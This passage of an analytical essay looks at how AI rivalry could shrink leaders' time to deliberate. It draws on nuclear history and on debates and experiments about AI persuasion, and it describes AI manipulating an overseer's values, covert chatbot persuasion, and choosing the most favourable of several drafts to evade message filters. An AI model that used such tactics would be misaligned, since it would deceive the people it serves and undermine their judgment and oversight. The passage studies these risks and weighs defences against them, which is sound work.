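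The argument rests on growth rates and a simple economic model. It gives stronger support to the claim that leaders will face more momentous decisions each year than to the claim that each crisis will be shorter. Ten times as many inventions per decade would not make an army cross a border ten times faster, and physical limits would slow many wars however quickly AI planned them. Cyberattacks and financial panics have fewer such limits. Even if no crisis were shorter, a government that once had ten years between major decisions might have only one year.

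### What AI advice can speed up

Advice would improve as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast better than the best human forecasters, check arguments, predict the effects of policies, and eventually help with ethics and long-range strategy. A president could have a thousand AI analysts examine a proposal overnight. Leaders could then establish the facts and work out the consequences of a decision much faster.

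Even as events speed up, people may not be able to make up their minds or reach agreement any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse name the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions as the main bottlenecks. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make this much faster. Leaders need time to learn enough to understand an AI's advice and to find out whether they can trust it. Many choose advisers for their loyalty and shared ideology, and they may likewise follow only the AI advice they already like. Societies also learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which will be too slow to keep up with events.

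These slow parts limit how much the fast ones help. Suppose a decision takes ten days, eight for analysis and two for ministers to argue it out and win over their allies. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, it takes about two hours, but the whole decision still takes just over two days. If events are moving ten times faster, the government has only one day, so it must cut short the argument among the ministers, which is the part most likely to change what they want.

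Some of the slow work can start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend training officials now to use AI, and removing the rules that keep the best models from civil servants who work on sensitive subjects. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the period of rapid change has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers, so that nobody wastes time arguing about whether it has. Preparation like this helps most with decisions that people can foresee, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that most of the new technologies may be ones nobody has imagined yet.

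## Nuclear decisions made under race pressure

Governments have already had to make irreversible decisions about a powerful new technology while worrying about a rival. Four American decisions between 1944 and 1962 show how much time mattered and how the people in charge used it.

### The German bomb that did not exist

The United States and Britain began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The same fear led the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat to join the laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay on leaving the project, Rotblat recalled hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Meanwhile, the physicist Niels Bohr was telling Rotblat that he feared an arms race between East and West.

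Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up its atomic bomb project. Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to quit on moral grounds once the German threat had gone, as Holdren wrote in *Retrospective*.

Rotblat asked others why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some wanted to delay the debate until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives. Others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. By Rotblat's account, these were the scientists with a social conscience, and most of the rest were content to let someone else decide. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure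 could not prompt a debate.

In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to other nations before using it, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within two months. By then Germany had surrendered, ending the race that had justified the project, but Japan was still fighting and Leslie Groves, the project's director, saw the Soviet Union as another rival. The scientists who had postponed debate about the bomb until after the first test had only three weeks for it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

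### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 a United States committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal tried to prevent another nuclear arms race by proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. A government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant, which would give everyone else many months of warning.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no Security Council member could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before negotiating controls, and neither government would go first. Baruch's plan passed a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

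Both sides had reasons to let the plan fail. Many American officials thought a Soviet bomb was a long way off, so they saw little need to compromise. Stalin already had a crash programme, and the plan would have stopped it while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any agreement that included inspections. By the mid-1950s, both governments conceded that inspectors could no longer be sure of finding all the bomb material already produced.

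### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, lists other events since early 1948: a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin, and the fall of Peking to Mao's army. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

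The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met for two days that October. None of the members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they thought that nobody could find out whether a design worked without building and exploding it, so they could not recommend studying the question first and deciding later. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and for studies of how to make more bomb material.

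The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, because its power had no upper limit and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought it was not certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and that American work on it would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets did build and use one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

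In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, and so a broken pledge, even without inspectors. Their argument was about payoffs as well as morals. In the reflect-or-rush games, rushing is tempting because the player who goes second loses so much, but Fermi and Rabi argued that the United States could tolerate going second.

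President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after meeting with three senior advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it. His advisers said they could, and he concluded that he had no choice and announced the decision that day. Nobody had put to Moscow Fermi and Rabi's proposal that countries pledge not to develop the weapon.

The United States had more time to decide about the hydrogen bomb than that meeting suggests. Seven months later, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full-scale one in 1955. York concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right.

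Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, a pledge of restraint would probably have failed. But the United States could have waited without Soviet goodwill, as long as it could detect a Soviet test and survive a late start. Testing, by contrast, showed that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which no later government could undo.

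### Six days in October

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he and his advisers talked mainly about air strikes and invasion, and Kennedy seemed sure that he would at least bomb the missiles. By the time he spoke to the public on 22 October, he had chosen a naval blockade.

During those six days, the advisers had argued about what Moscow would do after an attack, and an air force commander had told Kennedy that even a large strike might not destroy every missile. A blockade had come to look attractive because Kennedy could tighten or lift it, whereas he could not take back an air strike. The Americans didn't know that there were dozens of short-range nuclear weapons on the island, which Soviet troops might have used against an invasion.

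Kennedy could take those days to deliberate partly because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. The main pressure came from construction at the missile sites, which Kennedy's advisers expected to be complete soon. An overseer whose rival's AI detects everything immediately may never get a similar period of private thought.

More time also meant more chances for accidents. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. The same day American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, its captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the other three in its group. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade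 Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

### Minutes of warning

Long-range missiles cut the time for deliberation from days to minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a missile took about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and the president would learn of it only after some of that time had passed.

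| Warning system | Warning before impact |
|---|---|
| Radar for long-range missiles, early 1960s | about 15 minutes |
| Satellites that detect the heat of a launch, 1970s | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Radar for missiles from submarines near the coast | 3 to 7 minutes |

A government can plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate, or it can plan to launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. The second plan, called launch under attack, protects missiles in silos the enemy can locate but leaves little time. Once officers had checked the warning and reached the president, he would have had three to seven minutes to decide.

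On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reported a Soviet attack. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, later described how a military aide phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and reported about 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. Ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Kimball (2019) dates the calls to another false alarm, in June 1980.

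A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents apparently caused the June alarms. NORAD's messages normally showed "000" missiles, but some of the zeros turned into twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that the alert might have escalated much further if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, an unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

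On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system failed. A satellite reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false. He reasoned that the United States would open a war with a barrage rather than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and he distrusted the new satellites. He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed but had not, the National Security Archive reports. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for a launch, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

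Petrov's reasoning was sensible but fragile. The same rule would have made the 2,200 missiles reported to Brzezinski look real. In both countries, having a second set of sensors that didn't share the fault and a few minutes to check them helped most.

### Buying time back

Missile submarines gave leaders the most time, because an enemy could not find and destroy them all in a surprise attack. A government with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, does not have to act on a doubtful warning. In the earlier satellite example, an hour's review was worthwhile only if the risk was below 3.3%. Backup satellites that cut the harm of going second from 300 units to 50 would raise that threshold to 20%.

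Both superpowers kept land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued that building launch under attack into American war plans in the late 1970s weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack first. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass on launch orders if contact with the leadership had been lost and nuclear explosions were under way. This moved the final decision from the national leaders to a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter may also have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning alone, since they could count on retaliation after their deaths.

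The hotline, a direct teletype link that the two governments set up in 1963, addressed a different delay. During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. Having a direct link did not guarantee that the governments would communicate well. Brezhnev's complaint about the 1979 alarm reached Carter five days later through the Soviet ambassador, and American officials drafted a reply that one of their colleagues called "snotty".

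Electronic locks helped by keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with national leaders. In 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops who were losing a battle could not fire the weapons without a code. But an enemy might kill the few people who have the codes, and governments have sometimes responded to that worry by authorizing commanders in advance to use the weapons.

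Treaties could remove the weapons that left leaders the least time to decide. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes. A 1987 treaty eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, so governments can lose the decision time they gain by treaty.

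### How far the comparison goes

Rivals with corrigible AI would lack several of these advantages. As Herd noted in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly because making bomb material requires large and expensive plants. Soviet spies obtained American designs during the Second World War, but Soviet engineers still didn't build a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

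Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting a Soviet test because nuclear explosions leave traces in the air. An AI developer, however, can test a dangerous new ability inside an ordinary data centre. Rivals may see the building from a satellite without learning what the computers are doing, so any agreement would need other ways of checking compliance.

The most important difference from AI may be that a country could have enough nuclear weapons. Once it could destroy its enemy after suffering an attack, more weapons added little, so Oppenheimer's majority could argue that atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a hydrogen bomb. If AI helps to build better AI, a small lead could keep growing, and a rival that stopped when it had enough capability might no longer have enough a year later.

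AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. In 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss whether AI could locate and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or greatly improve missile defence. They think deterrence will probably survive. If it does, governments with AI would still have a strong reason not to attack one another, and they would keep some of the time to reflect that submarines gave them. A private company has no submarines, so it would have to depend on its government for that protection.

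Nuclear competition was also less stable than it looks. One reply to *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that warning systems have grown into ever larger networks, so better sensors do not necessarily mean fewer false alarms. The AI race already has more than three contenders, and the same reply argues that a contest among three nuclear peers is less stable than one between two.

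### What the near misses show

Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945. Optimists see this as evidence that people handle dangerous technology well when it matters. Buck Shlegeris's *How good is humanity at coordination?* presents the dispute as a dialogue. Shlegeris argues that someone who expected governments to be reckless would have won most bets about their behaviour, including whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. His opponent answers that this person would have lost the only bet that mattered, which was whether there would be a nuclear war.

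The number of nuclear near misses can support optimism. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, written in 2020, discusses a remark by Anders Sandberg, who studies global catastrophes, that if the world has come close to nuclear war many times without having one, luck is a poor explanation and something probably pushes people away from disaster at the last moment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in the comments under Shlegeris's dialogue that there is probably some "filter" against the worst failures, even if nobody knows what it is.

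A simple calculation shows how much this can prove. Suppose there have been 20 independent near misses, each with the same chance of ending in nuclear war.

| Chance of war in each near miss | Chance of surviving all 20 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |

Humanity's survival is strong evidence that a typical near miss was less dangerous than Kennedy thought the Cuban crisis was. But it is weak evidence on whether the risk was 1% or closer to 3% or 4%. Even a 1% risk each time would add up to a 63% chance of war over a hundred near misses. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same record. Other fields have about 100 close calls for each accident, so if there were many more nuclear close calls than the public knows about, the world was lucky to escape.

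There is a deeper objection, which is that nobody would be around to count the failures. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how this misleads survivors, mainly with natural disasters in mind. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

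*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Survivors who judged the danger by their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, every surviving world would have a history without one, however great the danger had been.

This matters much less if most people would survive. With *Q* at 90%, the survivors' figure is 47%, close to the true 50%. *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that a war could have destroyed most of the United States and the Soviet Union and still left people elsewhere to record it. Shah added that no man-made disaster has killed even 10% of humanity, although such a disaster would have left plenty of people to notice it.

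Sandberg also proposed a test. If survivors' luck explained the record, there should be the fewest near misses in the years with the largest arsenals, because a war in those years would have left the fewest observers. He found roughly the opposite and called this "weirdly reassuring".

Philosophers have not settled how to reason about such cases, and the choice of rule can matter a lot. One commenter on Shlegeris's dialogue compared two hypotheses, starting from even odds.

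| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans are competent** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Humans are less competent** | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Suppose we find that everyone has survived. If we compare ourselves only with the other people who would exist under each hypothesis, the chance that humans are competent rises only to 52%, because nearly all of those people live in undamaged worlds either way. If we also favour hypotheses under which more people exist, it rises to 87.5%. When the worst outcome kills half of humanity instead of everyone, the first method gives 81%, and the two methods nearly agree. For nuclear war, the survivors' objection therefore weakens the optimists' evidence but doesn't remove it.

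People often react strongly, though late, when they can see danger coming, but this real force against disaster may not help rival overseers much. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* contrasts this reaction with people's poor advance planning. According to the post, the reaction needs some minimum of warning and may be weaker when a threat is unfamiliar. A commenter added that if AI improves fast enough, people will panic only when it is too late. Kennedy and Petrov both knew that a mistake could kill millions within the hour, but a government that uses its AI to lock in the long-run future according to values it has barely examined may see no danger.

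## Rival AI systems that manipulate an overseer

A rival may also have shaped a government's barely examined values. A corrigible AI does what its principal wants, so anyone who changes what the principal wants also changes what the AI does. If a rival convinces a government that its missile defences are immoral, the government will order its AI to switch them off, and the AI will comply. The rival can then disable the defences without stealing the AI or breaking its safeguards.

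A value-aligned AI would be harder to redirect in this way, because it does not take its aims from A's latest opinions. Wei Dai wrote in 2018 that "in some ways corrigibility is actually opposed to safety". A commenter replied that the problem might be whom the AI obeys. Developers could build an AI that defers to an idealised version of its principal, or to the principal in some safe environment. But nobody has shown how to do that, and a government would have to agree to let its AI obey a hypothetical, wiser version of that government.

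### Why attack may be easier than defence

Wei Dai argued that once several AIs serve different owners, each owner has a strong incentive to use their AI to manipulate the other owners' values, even if the victims lose more than the manipulator gains. He also expected attacking to be easier than defending, because an attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started doing things that help the attacker. This makes manipulation an ordinary optimisation problem that AI can learn to solve through practice. A defender has to teach an AI to stop manipulation while letting useful information through, and it is unclear how to tell the two apart.

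Later experiments are consistent with both parts of this argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested roughly what Wei Dai's attacker would do. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small, freely downloadable model shifted opinions by about 9 percentage points instead of 6, which at least matched a much larger commercial model.

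The defender's task looks harder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons that the person is free to reject. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and counted the manipulative cues in its messages. The number of cues did not reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a filter that looked for such cues could miss the messages that work. The researchers could easily measure whether people had changed their minds, but that measure did not separate people persuaded by good reasons from people who had been manipulated.

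### Whose values are easiest to change

Wei Dai described a second asymmetry, between people with simple values and people whose values are complex or uncertain. Suppose A wants only to control as much territory as possible, while B cares about freedom, welfare and future generations and has not decided how to weigh them. A can tell its AI exactly what to protect and ignore every argument about ethics, but B can't, because some of those arguments might be good. Wei Dai thought A would have a substantial advantage both in manipulating others and in protecting itself. If he is right, the overseers who most want to reflect are the easiest to manipulate.

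Two items on Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail concern persuasion. In "persuasion as fragility", once A has altered B's aims, changing A's mind would not restore them, even if B is as good at persuasion as A. In "asymmetric persuasion", equally skilled persuaders could have very different success because some values are easier to spread than others. Christiano later gave the example of people who simply want something to spread from Earth throughout the universe, and who tend to benefit when competition influences what everyone ends up valuing.

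Persuasion is also a problem for Christiano's proposal to keep deliberation apart from competition, because Alice and Bob can manipulate each other in the same conversations they learn from. Fear of manipulation gives each a reason to get smarter faster than the other, and perhaps to hand decisions to an AI they don't trust. Christiano wrote, "I don't think intent alignment addresses this problem", and was not sure the problem had any clean solution.

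### How persuasive AI is now

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement out of 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model increased the shift in agreement by about 1.6 points. Two same-sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. An overseer with a smaller model may therefore not be far behind its rivals in persuasion, even if it is much weaker in other ways.

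The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

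*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The effects below are in points out of 100, relative to a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
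| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words.

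Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI asked people to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who had not.

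All these participants had agreed to talk with someone who would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

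The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects equal shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. Those who did receive the argument still moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so rare exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less keen to keep using it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a model had a large effect on opinions when told to argue a side, but no detectable effect when left to discuss the topic naturally.

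Cruder attempts are easier to notice. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites reports that some election campaigns and secret influence operations already use AI to chat with voters by text. Such an operation can at least choose its targets and topics, which the hidden chatbot could not.

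### From opinions to values

None of these experiments tried to change what anyone fundamentally wants, so Wei Dai's stronger claim, that AI could rewrite people's values, remains untested. A 13-point shift on a policy question, which shrank to 2 points by the following year, is a much smaller change than turning a head of government against their own country's defence. The experiments also provide little evidence about a much more capable AI that spends months on one person, knows that person's fears and can recruit their friends. A head of government would have expert advisers, but a rival would have far more reason to make the effort.

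A rival may not need to change anyone's values, though. An effect that fades within months is enough if the principal gives an irreversible order within the hour. The petition results also suggest that a president who already half wants to attack a neighbour may need only a push, which a third country that would profit from the war could supply.

One participant in a later debate with Wei Dai put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about one in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of the risk from misaligned AI. Such a catastrophe would require people to choose to use AI this way, targets who lack a good defence or decline to use one, and enormous damage. Wei Dai thought misalignment was at most five times as likely as AI persuasion to cause a problem on that scale. Both estimates are guesses, and the experiments are too unlike the scenario to show which is closer.

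### An AI that reads the messages first

Christiano suggested that automated systems could look at each incoming message and tell him what effect its sender intended. He could then decide whether to read it and how to respond.

Wei Dai asked how such a system would recognise a slow attack. For example, he could tell his AI to talk to Christiano in his name over a long period to convert him to some moral theory. Each message might look like a normal conversation about ethics. A filter could compare the messages with what an uncorrupted Wei Dai would probably say, but it would then also penalise him for honestly changing his mind. His AI might warn him that a new idea would increase his chances of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to work together to fix them, because any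 proposed correction could be part of an attack.

The filter Christiano had in mind would examine how a message affects the listener. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will mislead someone, an equally capable defender can predict it too.

He sketched the following argument for this, with invented numbers. A's AI thinks there is a 50% chance that A would favour an alliance with B after ideal reflection. Left alone, A reaches the right answer 80% of the time, so if A says yes, the AI is 80% confident that the alliance is right. B then sends a message that makes A say yes 90% of the time if the alliance is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong.

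| | A says yes | A says no | AI's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the message** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **With the message** | 56% | 25% | 50% |

The first two columns show how confident the AI should be in the alliance after hearing A's answer. B's message raises the chance that A says yes from 50% to 80%, but an AI that understands the message gives a yes less weight. The message therefore makes A's answer less informative without pushing the AI's estimate in B's favour.

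A has still said yes, which is a problem because a corrigible AI is meant to follow its principal's word. An AI that treats that word as evidence can discount it. Christiano acknowledged that deference is quite different from treating someone's judgment as evidence. A corrigible AI could warn A about the message, but A might by then be too convinced to care.

The defender may also know less than the attacker. Suppose B's AI drafts five plausible remarks each time and sends the one that helps B most, so the defender never sees the other four. Any single remark looks innocent, but about 97% of those sent will be more favourable to B than a typical remark. The chance that ten in a row will all be more favourable than typical is about 73%, compared with about 0.1% for someone who chooses plausible remarks at random. Christiano expected a defender to notice such a pattern after a few instances.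 However, a sincere supporter of the alliance would also choose their best arguments, and the filter would have to avoid silencing them.

The AI could supply the counterarguments missing from a one-sided message instead of blocking it. Wei Dai objected that people can also fall for bad counterarguments. Friends might stop sending one another ideas for fear that the recipient's AI would talk them into the opposite view.

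### Isolation, verified channels and delay

Cutting off all contact would stop the messages. Wei Dai pointed out that this would have to include contact with other people, since a friend might unknowingly repeat what an AI had persuaded them of. He thought such isolation would greatly harm a person's moral development. Christiano considered a milder version, in which Alice and Bob deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. By then either might have decided to deceive the other. They could share detailed records of what they had done while apart, but he called such remedies exotic.

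He preferred to put off most moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. Until then, people's AIs would not treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and tell their AIs not to protect them. The plan also assumes that no irreversible moral choice comes up in the meantime, but competition among overseers may force one.

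Verified channels have fewer drawbacks. A government can use signatures and secure lines to confirm that a message came from its ally's foreign minister, which would stop impostors and fake crowds. But the check can't show whether someone has manipulated the minister. One commenter noted that small groups who trust one another could still deliberate, but that mistrust would keep their insights from reaching anyone else.

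Outside audits could help where the persuader is a company with millions of users. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so auditors can ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. Auditors would have much more trouble with a private correspondence with one head of state.

The experiments point to two other defences. One would be for a principal to limit rival AIs to short, slow messages, which was enough to remove AI's lead over the debaters. But people who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100, and said they had learned correspondingly less. The restriction would slow an honest ally's AI just as much.

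A cooling-off rule would require the principal to wait before carrying out certain decisions. If opinions behaved as they did in the 2025 experiments, about 60% of a conversation's effect would fade during a month's delay, as long as the rival did not keep talking to the principal. The effect of good arguments may fade too, and few governments could wait a month during a crisis. A principal could apply the delay only to changes to its AI's long-term instructions and let the AI respond to attacks in the meantime. This would help protect the principal's values but would do less to protect its judgment in an emergency.

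### Whether people can reason their way out

Rohin Shah thought Wei Dai had underestimated people by comparing human values to an image classifier, which can label ordinary photographs correctly but fail on a picture with a few carefully chosen changes. Shah agreed that quick intuitive judgments could be horribly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but he argued that people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't know enough to judge. He added that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures close to those they trained on.

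Wei Dai answered that some arguments are extremely persuasive but wrong, and that they may fool explicit reasoning as altered pictures fool an image classifier. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. He thought this check often protects people from other people, but doubted that it would withstand a more determined AI. Intuition and reasoning can also both be wrong in the same direction, and he suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human manipulators had already succeeded.

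The experiments give Shah only limited support. AI changed opinions most when it offered facts and evidence, which appeal to explicit reasoning, and people were bad at judging whether its claims were true. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

But those people had no AI of their own to help them. In the 2025 experiments, an automated checker's ratings of factual claims agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). A principal with a faithful AI could have it check every such claim before replying, which would remove much of the advantage of making false claims quickly. Checking would help less against the attack that worried Wei Dai most, a philosophical argument with an error that neither the principal nor the AI knows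 how to find. He accepted that people might eventually reach the right answer through explicit reasoning if they had enough time and could discuss it with well-meaning people, but thought this might be true of only a small fraction of people.

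## Bargaining with the help of AI

Rival overseers could give each other more time to reflect by agreeing to slow down. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both would gain from such a deal if each kept it. Governments and companies often fail to make deals like this. AI could remove some of the obstacles, but it could also let rivals bind themselves to incompatible demands before thinking those demands through.

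### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two states can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

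More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range has width *a* + *b*, the total losses from fighting, so there is always some bargain both prefer. The range is even wider if the leaders dislike gambling.

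Fearon considered three reasons why rational leaders might still miss these bargains: private information, inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

Private information matters because leaders have reasons to misrepresent it. If each side is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them so, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. Leaders can make their warnings more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that can itself bring on the war.

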